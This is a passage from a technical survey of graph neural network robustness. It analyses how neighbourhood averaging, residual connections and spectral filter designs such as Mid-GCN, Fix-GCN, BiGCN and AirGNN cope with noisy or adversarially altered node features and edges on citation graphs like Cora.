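Neither paper studied honest nodes whose features an attacker had changed. Making a node resemble its neighbours, or camouflage, does not help every attacker. If a Cora paper's neighbours share its topic, making it resemble them does not lead to a misclassification. A fraudster does benefit from resembling his honest neighbours, because they belong to a different class. Averaging blends his features with theirs, so it helps him even if he doesn't change his features. Tang and colleagues give this as a reason why ordinary GNNs detect anomalies poorly.

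### What one round of averaging removes

Even if the signal is smooth and the alteration is rough, averaging can harm the signal more than it helps. Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath (2021), in *Graph Convolution for Semi-Supervised Classification*, analysed this trade-off using the contextual stochastic block model, which generates random graphs with two classes. Two nodes are linked with probability p if they belong to the same class and q otherwise. Each node's features are its class mean plus Gaussian noise, which represents natural variation within the class rather than an attack.

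Suppose that a node averages over D nodes. About p/(p + q) of them belong to its own class, so the average features of the two classes move towards each other. The distance between them shrinks by the factor (p − q)/(p + q), which equals 2h − 1. The noise terms are independent, so their average has a variance D times smaller and a standard deviation √D times smaller. One round therefore multiplies the ratio of class distance to noise by

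(2h − 1) × √D

Averaging helps if this number is above 1.

| Homophily h | D = 4 | D = 25 | D = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

When a node has few neighbours, averaging helps only if nearly all of them share its class, but with a hundred neighbours a modest majority is enough.

Baranwal and colleagues proved a matching result for linear classifiers. Without the graph, no linear boundary separates the classes if the distance between their means is no larger than about the standard deviation of one feature. One round of averaging makes the classes separable at distances roughly √D times smaller, up to a logarithmic factor, where D is the average degree. Below that, they remain inseparable. The proof assumes that D grows faster than (log n)², which is about 62 for a graph of Cora's size. Cora papers have about four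 links on average, so the theorem explains why averaging helps there but does not predict by how much.

A second theorem in the paper covers applying a trained classifier to a new graph. The classifier still works well when the new graph has different values of p and q, provided the features come from the same distribution as before. A feature attack violates this condition.

Smoothing also helps some nodes in a graph more than others. *A Metadata-Driven Approach to Understand Graph Neural Networks* (2023) extends the model to unequal degrees and proves that nodes with high expected degrees are more likely to be linearly separable after averaging. Nodes with few links get the least noise reduction and therefore the least protection.

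### What further rounds remove

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks*, followed the same two effects over many rounds. They call the shrinking distance between classes the mixing effect and the shrinking noise the denoising effect. Each round multiplies the distance between classes by (p − q)/(p + q). Denoising depends on reaching new nodes, so it almost stops once the averages cover the whole graph. On a graph with N nodes, the variance of the noise never falls below 1/N of its original value.

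In random graphs, any two nodes are only a few links apart, so the best number of rounds grows no faster than log N / log(log N), up to a constant factor. For a million nodes, this expression is below ten. *Graph Attention is Not Always Beneficial* (2024) uses a similar argument, based on the longest distance between two nodes, to bound the number of layers that can reduce the variance.

One way to avoid this limit is to change the operator. *Analysis of Corrected Graph Convolutions* (2024) studies averaging with the zero-frequency pattern removed, which would otherwise persist through any number of rounds. Each round then cuts the classification error by a constant factor until the error reaches a minimum that depends only on how strongly the links reflect the classes.

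Wu, Chen and colleagues also analysed the residual connection in APPNP, which weakens both effects. With h = 0.8, plain averaging leaves 60% of the distance between the classes after one round, 36% after two and 22% after three, and the distance keeps shrinking towards zero. With α = 0.1, APPNP keeps at least 22% of it, but the variance of the noise stays above a floor proportional to α². In their experiments, APPNP withstood extra rounds better than plain averaging, but its best accuracy was lower on large graphs and on graphs with strong communities.

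### An experiment with noisy nodes

Liu and colleagues tested this trade-off on real graphs in 2021. They replaced the features of a random 10% of the nodes in Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed with values drawn from a standard normal distribution. They then measured accuracy separately on the noisy and normal nodes, averaging over ten random choices of noisy nodes.

The networks were GCN, APPNP and GCNII, each with and without residual connections, at up to 16 layers. GCNII feeds the starting features back into every layer, as APPNP does, but also has trained weights in each layer. The deeper versions of APPNP add only rounds of averaging and keep the MLP at two layers.

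They first found that averaging makes a network more resilient to abnormal features, but that too much of it lowers accuracy on both noisy and normal nodes. Without residual connections, adding layers raised accuracy on noisy nodes considerably before it began to fall. On Cora's normal nodes, accuracy fell after about two layers in the GCN and GCNII and after about ten rounds of averaging in APPNP.

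Averaging alone may not explain why the GCN and GCNII got worse so much earlier, because each of their extra layers also adds weights to train. Wu, Chen and colleagues compared networks with and without trained weights in each layer on the same three graphs. Both were about equally accurate when shallow, but beyond ten layers the networks with weights did much worse.

Liu and colleagues also found that residual connections let normal nodes benefit from more layers but make the network more fragile to abnormal features. With these connections, accuracy on normal nodes kept rising with depth, except in the GCN, where they blame an unsuitable type of residual connection. Accuracy on noisy nodes rose only slightly before it fell. Their explanation for the general pattern is that the connections bring back details that help to tell classes apart in normal nodes, but bring back the noise in noisy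 ones.

The *Appendix for Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Residual* gives exact accuracies for APPNP on Cora at several noise levels:

| Share of noisy nodes | Noisy nodes, with residual | Noisy nodes, without residual | Normal nodes, with residual | Normal nodes, without residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 16.7% | 46.9% | 77.3% | 76.1% |
| 10% | 17.0% | 44.2% | 71.2% | 70.9% |
| 20% | 19.3% | 38.1% | 62.2% | 59.9% |
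| 30% | 17.8% | 35.4% | 53.0% | 49.7% |

With the residual connection, APPNP's accuracy on noisy nodes was little better than the 14% expected from guessing among seven classes. Removing the connection raised accuracy on these nodes by 27 points when 10% of the nodes were noisy. Accuracy on normal nodes fell by 0.3 points, much less than the variation between runs.

Even so, smoothing repaired only part of the damage. APPNP classified 84.2% of the test papers correctly on clean data. With 10% of nodes noisy, it classified fewer than half of the noisy nodes correctly, and its accuracy on the untouched nodes fell by about 13 points. Averaging itself probably caused much of the fall on untouched nodes. If every paper had four links and no two neighbourhoods overlapped, each paper would have 16 others within two links, and the chance that at least one of them was noisy would be 81%.

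The noise was also very strong. A row of 1,433 standard normal numbers has a length of about 38, while the 0/1 row of a 19-word paper has a length of about 4.4. The experiment therefore tests recovery from severe, untargeted corruption, whereas an attacker would probably make smaller, targeted changes. Liu and colleagues used the two findings to design AirGNN, which sets the strength of the residual connection separately for each node.

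### Random noise and a chosen change

The theory and the experiment both use noise that has no relation to the graph. As in NT and Maehara's analysis, the expected share of its energy that survives L rounds is the average squared gain, which can also be written as

trace(Â²ᴸ)/n

On the six-node ring, this share was 0.235 after two rounds, but it stayed at 1 for a perturbation made up entirely of the zero-frequency pattern.

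On the largest connected part of Cora, which has 2,485 papers, random noise puts on average only 1/2,485 of its energy into the pattern that smoothing leaves unchanged. Smoothing can therefore remove nearly all of a random disturbance but none of an equally large one that an attacker has chosen to match that pattern.

The attacker can also choose which words to change. In a linear GCN, a change ΔX moves the class scores by Âᴸ ΔX W. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* proves that, among changes of the same length, the one that moves the scores most is the product of two independent parts. One part sets the size of the change at each node, which is proportional to √(dᵢ + 1) whatever the network's depth. The other sets the mix of words and depends only on the trained weights.

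The second part gives the attacker a large advantage that smoothing does not reduce, because averaging mixes nodes, not words. On Cora, W has 1,433 rows but only seven columns, so at most seven independent directions in the space of words affect the scores. Random noise spreads its energy over all 1,433 directions. A change of the same energy along the most sensitive direction moves the scores at least 1,433/7, or about 205, times as much as the noise does, measured in squared length.

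The theorem gives a worst-case result, assuming that the attacker can edit every node, features can take any value, and the network has no ReLU. The optimal change pushes all nodes in roughly the same direction, so nodes that already belong to the class it favours may stay correctly classified.

Removing the zero-frequency pattern from the operator, as the corrected convolutions do, would block this particular change. But the filter must still keep the class signal, so if an attacker imitates the smooth pattern of a wrong class, the filter will keep the imitation too.

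How well the fourth premise holds therefore depends less on what attackers know than on which nodes they can edit. Anyone can look up a citation graph and compute Â, and Nettack already accounts for the averaging. But an attacker who can edit only one node cannot build a smooth pattern across the graph. The share of a one-node change's energy that survives smoothing, averaged over all nodes, is trace(Â²ᴸ)/n, the same as for random noise. The share varies widely between nodes. For example, if two papers link only to each other, a change to either keeps half its energy however many rounds follow.

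### What happens if the edges are wrong

Real attackers may also change a graph's edges, but both anomaly-detection papers explicitly assume that all edges are reliable. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering Graph Representation Learning with Test-Time Graph Transformation*, point out that small changes to the edges can severely degrade a GNN. Wrong edges also do harm without an attacker. Baranwal and colleagues warned in 2021 that averaging can be a disadvantage if the edges carry little information about the classes and the features are already clean.

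Suppose there are two classes, the average weights every node equally, and a paper has four links, all to papers of its own class. An attacker adds four links to papers of the other class. The average now covers five papers of the right class, counting the paper itself, and four of the wrong one. This leaves the paper at only a ninth of its original distance from the midpoint between the classes, although the attacker changed no words. An MLP, which ignores the links, would classify the paper as before.

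## Defences that change the shape of the filter

Several defences apply one filter to every node, as the GCN does, but change its gain curve to make it harder to attack. Most were tested against edge attacks, and success against those is weak evidence of robustness to feature attacks.

### Changed edges and changed features

After training, a feature change ΔX moves the class scores ÂᴸXW of a linear GCN by ÂᴸΔXW. The operator itself stays the same, so the damage depends on the gain at the frequencies where ΔX lies. If the attacker changes edges, Â becomes a different matrix Â′, and the scores change by

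(Â′ᴸ − Âᴸ)XW

The features are now correct, but the network filters them along the wrong patterns and with the wrong gains, so the damage depends on how much the filter changes.

A filter can do well on one of these and badly on the other. For example, an MLP amounts to a filter with gain 1 at every frequency, so changing edges has no effect on it, but it passes every feature change at full size. A proof that a filter barely changes when edges change is therefore not evidence that it is robust to ΔX. If the attacker changes the data before training, the weights W also change, and neither formula covers that.

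### How far one edge moves each frequency

Most of these defences use the normalised adjacency matrix without self-loops, S = D^(-1/2)AD^(-1/2). In this subsection and the next two, frequencies are those of I − S and run from 0 to 2. A pattern at frequency λ is an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue μ = 1 − λ. Adding a link between two nodes changes μ by approximately

2ab − μ(a² + b²)

Here a and b are the pattern's values at the two nodes, each divided by the square root of that node's degree. Removing a link has the opposite effect. The table shows the change for a link between nodes with equal values and for a link between nodes with opposite values.

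| New link joins | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| equal values (b = a) | +0.4a² | +2a² | +3.6a² |
| opposite values (b = −a) | −3.6a² | −2a² | −0.4a² |

Two papers used this formula and came to trust different frequencies. Chang, Rong and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Low-Pass Filters Are Robust in Graph Convolutional Networks*, proved that a low-frequency pattern can move less than a high-frequency one, provided its eigenvalue lies in a certain interval. Write P = 2ab and Q = a² + b² for the low-frequency pattern, and K for the amount by which the link shifts the high-frequency pattern. The interval is

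(P − K)/Q < μ < (P + K)/Q, with μ also between 0 and 1

The link has no effect on the low-frequency pattern when μ = P/Q, and the pattern shifts more the further μ is from P/Q. Outside the interval, the low-frequency pattern is the less robust of the two.

The theorem in *Not All Low-Pass Filters are Robust in Graph Convolutional Networks* is better read as a motivation than as a guarantee, because the proof in the appendix assumes that the patterns' values are never negative. This is close to the case in the first row of the table. On a connected graph, only the pattern at frequency 0 satisfies the assumption, since every other pattern is perpendicular to that one and must have values of both signs. A false link between two classes also tends to join nodes with opposite values in the class pattern, which is the case in the second row, where low frequencies move most.

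The interval also depends on which edge the attacker changes, so it does not give a fixed cut-off. Chang and colleagues' defence, GCN-LFR, instead treats the lowest 5% to 50% of frequencies as robust and picks the exact share by grid search. Each training step trains either the ordinary GCN or an auxiliary network that uses these low-frequency components, chosen at random with equal odds by default. This is meant to transfer the robustness of the low frequencies to the GCN's weights. The GCN then predicts with its usual filter, so GCN-LFR changes how the weights are learned but not the gain curve at prediction time.

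*GARNET* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested GCN-LFR independently while evaluating its own defence. It used Nettack, changing five edges per target, and Metattack, changing up to 20% of the edges. Metattack changes edges before training to lower accuracy on the whole test set.

| Test | GCN | GCN-LFR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cora, Nettack | 55.7% | 53.7% |
| Cora, Metattack | 56.3% | 65.4% |
| PubMed, Nettack | 66.7% | 68.5% |
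| PubMed, Metattack | 77.2% | 78.3% |

Only the nine-point gain on Cora under Metattack is large compared with the variation between runs. Chang and colleagues reported no loss of accuracy on clean graphs, but in Deng and colleagues' Metattack experiments, GCN-LFR was less accurate than the GCN by about four points on clean Cora and five on clean PubMed.

Huang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Mid-Pass Filtering Graph Convolutional Networks*, favour middle frequencies, around λ = 1. They compared the eigenvalues of Cora and CiteSeer before and after Metattack and found that the middle ones changed least. They also proved that the expected change in μ is smaller in size for middle frequencies than for low or high ones.

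The table shows how such a result can arise. If both kinds of link are equally likely, the average change is −1.6a² at λ = 0.2, zero at λ = 1 and +1.6a² at λ = 1.8. The average is zero at λ = 1 because increases and decreases cancel, but the average size of the change, ignoring sign, is 2a² in all three columns. An attacker picks links that push in one direction, so a small expected change is weak protection. The measured eigenvalues are better evidence, though they come from one attack that did not target the middle band.

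### Passing the middle band

Mid-GCN, the network of Huang and colleagues, uses the filter

(I − S)(I + S) = I − S², with gain g(λ) = λ(2 − λ)

The gain is 0 at λ = 0, rises to 1 at λ = 1 and returns to 0 at λ = 2. Since S² connects nodes two links apart, this filter does not directly use a node's immediate neighbours. Huang and colleagues see this as an advantage, because attackers do more harm by changing a node's own links than by changing links further away, and because the number of nodes two or more links away grows quickly.

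Another argument for the mid-pass filter is that the distance between the representations of two linked nodes u and v varies less when an attacker changes their degrees. A low-pass filter multiplies this distance by 1 − 1/√(dᵤdᵥ), or 0.75 if both nodes have four links, while the mid-pass filter leaves it unchanged unless the two share a neighbour. After Metattack with a budget of 25%, the average distance between linked Cora nodes with more than ten links had changed by 5.4% in the GCN and 2.7% in Mid-GCN. This is a flawed test of robustness, because an MLP would get a perfect score of 0% by ignoring the edges.

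The accuracy results are stronger. Under the same attack, the GCN's accuracy on Cora fell from 83.5% to 47.5%, while Mid-GCN's fell from 84.6% to 72.9%. On CiteSeer, the GCN ended at 56.9% and Mid-GCN at 69.1%. Pro-GNN, the previous best defence in the comparison, learns a cleaned-up graph during training and reached 69.7% on Cora and 69.0% on CiteSeer.

It is less clear that the middle frequencies produced these results. The full Mid-GCN has an adjustable setting α between 0 and 2:

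(αI − S)(I + S), with gain g(λ) = (α − 1 + λ)(2 − λ)

| Frequency λ | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.2 | −1.44 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues describe the filter as high-pass when α approaches 0 and low-pass when it approaches 2. Because accuracy under Metattack was stable for α between 0 and 0.7, they concluded that middle and high frequencies are critical to the defence. But at α = 0 the filter multiplies the lowest frequencies by about −2 and frequencies above λ = 1 by at most 0.25. It keeps the low frequencies with their sign reversed, which trained weights can undo. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of the middle band from that of the low band.

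With α = 1, the filter is badly suited to a feature attack on one node, because its gain peaks at frequency 1, which is exactly the average frequency of a single-node change in this Laplacian. If every node has four links and there are no short loops, one application of the filter leaves 78% of the length of such a change, compared with 45% after one round of GCN averaging. In the same graph, a pattern at λ = 0.2, about the average frequency of Cora's class patterns, keeps only 36% of its length with the mid-pass filter and 84% with GCN averaging. The mid-pass filter therefore shrinks the class signal more than the alteration, whereas the argument for smoothing requires the opposite.

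### An adjustable pass band

Khan, Ben Hamza and Youssef (2025), in *Fixed-Point Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, returned to low-pass filtering. They objected that a mid-pass filter may lose important structural information and that training Mid-GCN is unstable, because its filter can amplify some patterns at every layer. Mid-GCN's formula supports the second objection at α = 2, where the largest gain is 2.25, but not at α = 1, where the gain never exceeds 1.

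Their network, Fix-GCN, starts from the gain

h(λ) = 1 / ((1 + s)λ − sλ²)

where s is between 0 and 1. The gain equals 1 at λ = 1 for every s. With s = 0.2, the value they used, it is 4.3 at λ = 0.2 and 0.63 at λ = 2. For s up to 1/3 it falls over the whole range, so the filter is low-pass. Above 1/3 it rises again at the highest frequencies, and with s = 0.9 it reaches 5 at λ = 2. Accuracy under a mild Metattack was stable for s between 0.1 and 0.3, inside the low-pass range.

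Applying h exactly would require inverting a matrix, so Khan and colleagues rewrite the filter as an equation with the output H on both sides:

H = PH + X, with P = (1 − s)S + sS²

Fixed-point iteration solves such an equation by inserting the current estimate of H on the right-hand side, computing a new one and repeating. Each step mixes in the features of nodes one and two links away and then adds the original features again. Fix-GCN turns each step into a layer with trained weights:

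H⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = σ(P H⁽ˡ⁾ W⁽ˡ⁾ + X W̃⁽ˡ⁾)

The second term is a residual connection with its own weights W̃. When s = 0, the network is this connection added to a GCN without self-loops.

The two-layer network that Khan and colleagues tested does not reach the fixed point. At λ = 0, h is infinite because its denominator is zero, and each iteration adds another copy of the zero-frequency part of X. Ignoring the trained weights and σ, two steps with s = 0.2 starting from H = X give gains of 3 at λ = 0, 2.4 at λ = 0.2, 1 at λ = 1 and 0.76 at λ = 2. The network is therefore a milder low-pass filter than h. The original features enter at every step, so a high-frequency feature change can reach the output unless training makes W̃ small.

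Fix-GCN did better than Mid-GCN against strong edge attacks. The table gives accuracy under Metattack with a budget of 25% of the edges.

| Graph | GCN | Pro-GNN | Mid-GCN | Fix-GCN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 47.5% | 69.7% | 72.9% | 77.6% |
| CiteSeer | 56.9% | 69.0% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| PubMed | 75.5% | 86.8% | 77.8% | 86.9% |

With a budget of 5%, Mid-GCN was slightly ahead on Cora and CiteSeer. Most of the older models' figures on these datasets match those of Huang and colleagues down to the standard deviations, so Khan and colleagues probably copied them instead of rerunning the models. Differences of a point or two may therefore reflect different runs or data splits.

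### Filtering words as well as nodes

Every filter so far mixes values across nodes but keeps the columns of X separate. *BiGCN*, short for bi-directional GCN, also smooths across the columns. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021) distinguish noise in particular nodes from noise in particular features, such as a measurement error that affects one attribute everywhere. Averaging over neighbours cannot remove the second kind, because the neighbours share it.

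Their network treats each feature as a node in a second graph, whose weighted links represent correlations between features. The network learns these weights during training. To recover clean features Y from noisy features F, they minimise

‖Y − F‖² + c₁ tr(YᵀL₁Y) + c₂ tr(YL₂Yᵀ)

where L₁ is the Laplacian of the original graph and L₂ that of the feature graph. The first two terms are the denoising objective behind APPNP. The third penalises differences between linked features within the same node. For a component at frequency λ on the original graph and ν on the feature graph, the exact solution has the gain

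1 / (1 + c₁λ + c₂ν)

A component keeps its full size only if it is smooth across both nodes and features. With c₁ = c₂ = 1, a perturbation that is perfectly smooth across nodes (λ = 0) but has ν = 1 on the feature graph loses half its size, while node averaging alone would leave it unchanged. BiGCN approximates the solution with two rounds of an iterative method that alternates between the two filters.

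This could help against attackers who choose unusual combinations of words. It cannot help against a combination that is typical of a wrong class, because the filter must keep such combinations to classify unaltered papers. Chen and colleagues did not test either case. They added Gaussian noise to the features of some or all nodes, and in other tests flipped links at random. On Cora, with noise on every feature entry, BiGCN's accuracy fell from 82.5% at a standard deviation of 0.1 to 70.9% at 0.9. BiGCN was the most accurate of the models compared on the four other graphs, but not on Cora. Chen and colleagues state that denoising is different from robustness to adversarial attacks, so they did not compare BiGCN with defences against attacks.

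Truncating the feature matrix X to low rank also filters across words. The idea comes from edge defences. A matrix's singular values measure how much each of its independent patterns contributes to it. Deng and colleagues recount that Nettack and Metattack mainly enlarge the smallest singular values of the adjacency matrix, so an earlier defence, TSVD, rebuilds the matrix from only the largest ones, often the top 50. Applied to X, the same operation keeps the r strongest combinations of words with gain 1 and removes the others. This truncation does not use the edges, so an edge attack cannot affect it.

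Truncation reduces a small change δ to one paper's words to roughly the part of δ that lies along the r retained combinations. If δ is random, that part has on average only 3.5% of its squared length, for r = 50 and Cora's 1,433 words. But the strongest combinations come from words that occur together in many papers, such as the vocabulary of a topic. An attacker who adds several typical words of another topic makes a change along these combinations, and Nettack's rule for inconspicuous words favours such changes. Truncation should therefore remove random changes much better than plausible ones. The main experiments in *GARNET* change only edges, so they are not evidence that truncation defends against feature attacks.

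### How much of the evidence concerns features

| Defence | Tests with changed edges | Tests with changed features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCN-LFR | Nettack, Metattack | None in its three attack settings |
| Mid-GCN | Nettack, Metattack | Random 0/1 flips |
| Fix-GCN | Nettack, Metattack, random links, a test-time attack | Random 0/1 flips |
| BiGCN | Random wrong links | Gaussian noise |
| Low-rank truncation (of the adjacency matrix) | Nettack, Metattack, an attack on its largest components | None in the main experiments of Deng and colleagues |

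None of these tests used a feature attack that was computed to cause misclassification. Huang and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both use the term "feature attacks" for random flips, which are noise. In a Cora paper with 19 words, only 1.3% of the feature entries are 1, so nearly every random flip adds a word. These changes mostly miss the few combinations of words that affect the class scores.

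Even the results of this test depend on whether the features are rescaled. When Huang and colleagues rescaled the features after 70 flips on Cora, accuracy was 10% lower than without rescaling for the GCN and 21% lower for Pro-GNN, but Mid-GCN did better. If each paper received 70 flips, a 19-word paper would end up with about 87 words, and rescaling its row to sum to one would shrink the value of each genuine word to less than a quarter of what it was before.

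The two groups also disagree about how well Mid-GCN performs. Huang and colleagues found that it performed well with or without rescaling, while Khan and colleagues found that its accuracy dropped significantly at higher rates of flipping. Fix-GCN was the most accurate model at every rate on Cora and CiteSeer. Khan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the residual connection, which preserves the original features, rather than to the shape of the filter.

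That explanation fits poorly with Liu and colleagues' experiment on nodes with Gaussian noise for features, where APPNP's residual connection sharply lowered accuracy on the noisy nodes. However, Fix-GCN's connection has its own trained weights, so it can learn to ignore unhelpful features, while APPNP's has a fixed strength. The flips were also much weaker than the Gaussian noise. Khan and colleagues did not report Fix-GCN's accuracy without the connection, so the connection's contribution is unknown.

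### Low frequencies or the middle band

The two sides' theorems are compatible because Chang and colleagues compared low frequencies with high ones, while Huang and colleagues compared middle frequencies with both. The two sides disagree about which filter classifies better after an attack, and eigenvalues alone are not enough to settle this.

Khan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for favouring low frequencies: Fix-GCN beat Mid-GCN on all three citation graphs under the strongest Metattack. But the ordinary GCN is also low-pass, and it lost 36 points on Cora. Unlike the ordinary GCN, Fix-GCN has a residual connection and a direct path to nodes two links away, and either may explain more of the improvement than the gain curve does.

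Evidence that low frequencies resist attack also depends on which attack is used. On Cora, with 20% of the edges as the budget, TSVD raised the accuracy of a GNN with a learned filter from 74.3% to 78.5% under Metattack. Deng and colleagues also tested LowBlow, an edge attack designed to disturb the largest components, and the same network's accuracy was 26.0% with TSVD and 74.8% without a defence. LowBlow is easier to notice than Metattack because it does not keep the degree distribution close to the original, but its effect shows that the largest components had seemed stable partly because earlier attacks did not target them. Huang and colleagues did not test the middle band against a comparable attack.

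For feature attacks, the gain curves are more informative than any of these results. Mid-GCN with α = 1 is nearly the opposite of a low-pass filter. It completely removes the pattern at frequency 0 and keeps most of a change at one node. Random flips contain all frequencies equally. On the graph with four links per node, one application of the mid-pass filter keeps 61% of their squared length, compared with 20% for one round of GCN averaging. This may explain why Khan and colleagues found that Mid-GCN did badly when many entries were flipped.

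## Defences that smooth some nodes more than others

A fixed filter treats altered and unaltered nodes the same way. APPNP's residual connection preserved noise as well as useful detail, so in AirGNN (2021) Liu and colleagues made the connection's strength depend on how much each node differs from its neighbourhood. Other defences give less weight to individual neighbours or links that look out of place. All these methods compare nodes with each other, so they work best when the attacker can alter only a few of the nodes compared.

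### AirGNN's objective

Like APPNP, AirGNN starts with an MLP, whose output is a matrix X_in with one row per node. APPNP's objective combines a smoothness term with the squared distance between each node's smoothed representation and its row of X_in, so the pull back towards that row grows in proportion to the distance. A node whose row of X_in is very inaccurate is therefore pulled most strongly towards that inaccurate value.

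AirGNN uses the distance itself instead of its square:

λ Σᵢ ‖Xᵢ − (X_in)ᵢ‖₂ + (1 − λ) tr(Xᵀ(I − Â)X)

Here Xᵢ is the row of node i, and λ (not a graph frequency here) is a setting between 0 and 1 that balances the two terms. A sum of unsquared row lengths is called an ℓ21 norm. This penalty pulls each row towards its input with the same strength at any distance, so smoothing can overcome the pull when the input is far away. The penalty also tends to leave some rows exactly equal to their inputs.

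### The three update lines

Each round of AirGNN has three steps, where γ is a step size:

Y = (1 − 2γ(1 − λ)) X + 2γ(1 − λ) ÂX

βᵢ = max(1 − γλ / ‖Yᵢ − (X_in)ᵢ‖₂, 0)

new Xᵢ = (1 − βᵢ)(X_in)ᵢ + βᵢYᵢ

The first line is a gradient step on the smoothness term. Liu and colleagues set γ = 1/(2(1 − λ)), which reduces the step to ordinary averaging, Y = ÂX. The second line computes the node's deviation, the distance between its averaged row and its input, and converts it into a weight βᵢ between 0 and 1. The third line uses this weight to mix the input and the average, so a node with βᵢ near 1 ends up close to the average and a node with βᵢ = 0 keeps its input.

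If the deviation is below the threshold γλ, βᵢ is 0. If it is above, the new row lies exactly γλ from the average of the node's neighbourhood, in the direction of the input, so the residual connection can't move the node further than that, however extreme the input is. In APPNP, the residual connection moves the node by α times the deviation, which has no upper limit.

At λ = 0 every βᵢ is 1, and AirGNN becomes APPNP without a residual connection. As λ approaches 1, the threshold grows without limit and the network becomes an MLP. Liu and colleagues used ten rounds, which add no trainable weights and take little more computation than plain averaging. Because βᵢ depends on the data, AirGNN is a nonlinear smoother and has no fixed gain curve.

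### A node that agrees with its neighbours and two that do not

The published code for *AirGNN* (2021) includes an example for Cora that sets λ to 0.5, which gives γ = 1 and a threshold of 0.5. Suppose each node has a single number, positive for the right class and negative for the wrong one, and one node has three neighbours with the value 1. If all four averaging weights are 1/4 and the neighbours stay at 1, AirGNN and APPNP treat three different inputs as follows.

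| Node's input | Average Y, round 1 | Deviation | β | AirGNN, round 1 | AirGNN, many rounds | APPNP with α = 0.1, many rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 1.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.03 |
| −4 | −0.25 | 3.75 | 0.87 | −0.75 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| −40 | −9.25 | 30.75 | 0.98 | −9.75 | 0.33 | −4.29 |

AirGNN leaves the consistent node unchanged and restores the correct sign of both altered nodes. APPNP does as well as AirGNN on the moderate change but fails on the large one. The cap on the residual connection therefore matters most for large changes.

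In reality the neighbours' values change too. Suppose an unaltered neighbour has an input of 1 and is connected to one altered node at −4 and two other nodes at 1. In the first round, the average of these four values is −0.25, so the neighbour's deviation is 1.25 and its β is 0.6. A high β means that a node differs from its surroundings, which can happen because the node itself was altered or because a node near it was.

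### Tests with random noise

After training, Liu and colleagues replaced the features of 1% to 30% of the nodes with Gaussian noise. They compared AirGNN with GCN, APPNP, GCNII and GAT, a graph attention network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. On Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, AirGNN was the most accurate on the noisy nodes and also did better on the normal nodes. The *Appendix for Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Residual* gives exact figures for Cora.

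| Share of noisy nodes | AirGNN, noisy nodes | AirGNN, normal nodes | AirGNN, all nodes | APPNP with residual, all nodes | APPNP without residual, all nodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 47.4% | 79.1% | 77.5% | 74.3% | 74.6% |
| 10% | 43.3% | 74.1% | 71.0% | 65.7% | 68.2% |
| 20% | 36.2% | 62.5% | 57.2% | 53.6% | 55.6% |
| 30% | 33.7% | 52.7% | 47.0% | 42.5% | 45.5% |

On the noisy nodes, AirGNN did about as well as APPNP without a residual connection, which scored 44.2% at the 10% noise level. On the normal nodes, AirGNN was about three points better, but at high noise levels this gap shrank to less than the variation between runs. Most of the protection for noisy nodes therefore came from removing the residual connection, while the adaptive weight mainly recovered accuracy on the normal nodes.

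AirGNN was about as accurate as APPNP on clean data, with 83.9% against 84.2% on Cora, 72.6% against 71.9% on CiteSeer and 80.6% against 80.4% on PubMed.

Its accuracy fell quickly at high noise levels on some larger graphs, including Coauthor CS, a network of 18,333 researchers linked by joint papers. Liu and colleagues had chosen λ on clean data, and the value was far too high for a very noisy graph. Choosing λ again on noisy validation nodes improved accuracy greatly, but in practice this requires labelled nodes with the same corruption as the rest. Retuning α in APPNP did not solve the problem, because a single setting for the whole graph favoured the more numerous normal nodes.

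Jin and colleagues, three of whom also worked on AirGNN, ran a similar test in 2022. With noise on 30% of Cora's test nodes, accuracy over all test nodes was 58.5% for AirGNN, 48.3% for APPNP, 44.3% for GCN and 21.2% for GAT. AirGNN and APPNP both scored higher in this test than in the appendix, so the two set-ups probably differed in some way.

Jin and colleagues also proposed GTrans, which repairs the graph instead of changing the network. Before a trained network classifies the nodes, GTrans adjusts the features and edges by gradient descent. It looks for a graph on which the network classifies the labelled nodes correctly and each node's internal representation changes little when random edges are removed. On the noisy Cora graph, this raised GCN's accuracy from 44.3% to 67.4% and AirGNN's from 58.5% to 72.7%. AirGNN's averaging had therefore left much damage that GTrans could repair.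 However, GTrans needs clean labelled nodes, and this test used random noise instead of an attack.

### Tests with a feature attack

Liu and colleagues then used Nettack to attack the features of 40 randomly chosen test nodes, changing up to 80 feature entries. This is better evidence than random flips, because Nettack picks the words that most favour a wrong class. They compared AirGNN with the same four graph networks and an MLP on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. AirGNN was the most accurate on the attacked nodes, and its lead grew as Nettack was allowed more changes. The MLP was the most vulnerable. Liu and colleagues report these accuracies only as plotted curves.

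The MLP's result supports smoothing as a defence. It also indicates that the attack was direct, because an MLP cannot lose accuracy on a node whose own features stay the same.

To check whether β worked as intended, Liu and colleagues averaged its last-round values separately over the attacked nodes and the normal nodes. Each attacked node had 80 changes. The table also gives the averages from a test with noise on 10% of the nodes.

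| Graph | Attacked nodes | Normal nodes in the attack test | Noisy nodes | Normal nodes in the noise test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 0.987 | 0.922 | 0.998 | 0.924 |
| CiteSeer | 0.930 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.807 |
| PubMed | 0.959 | 0.826 | 0.996 | 0.869 |

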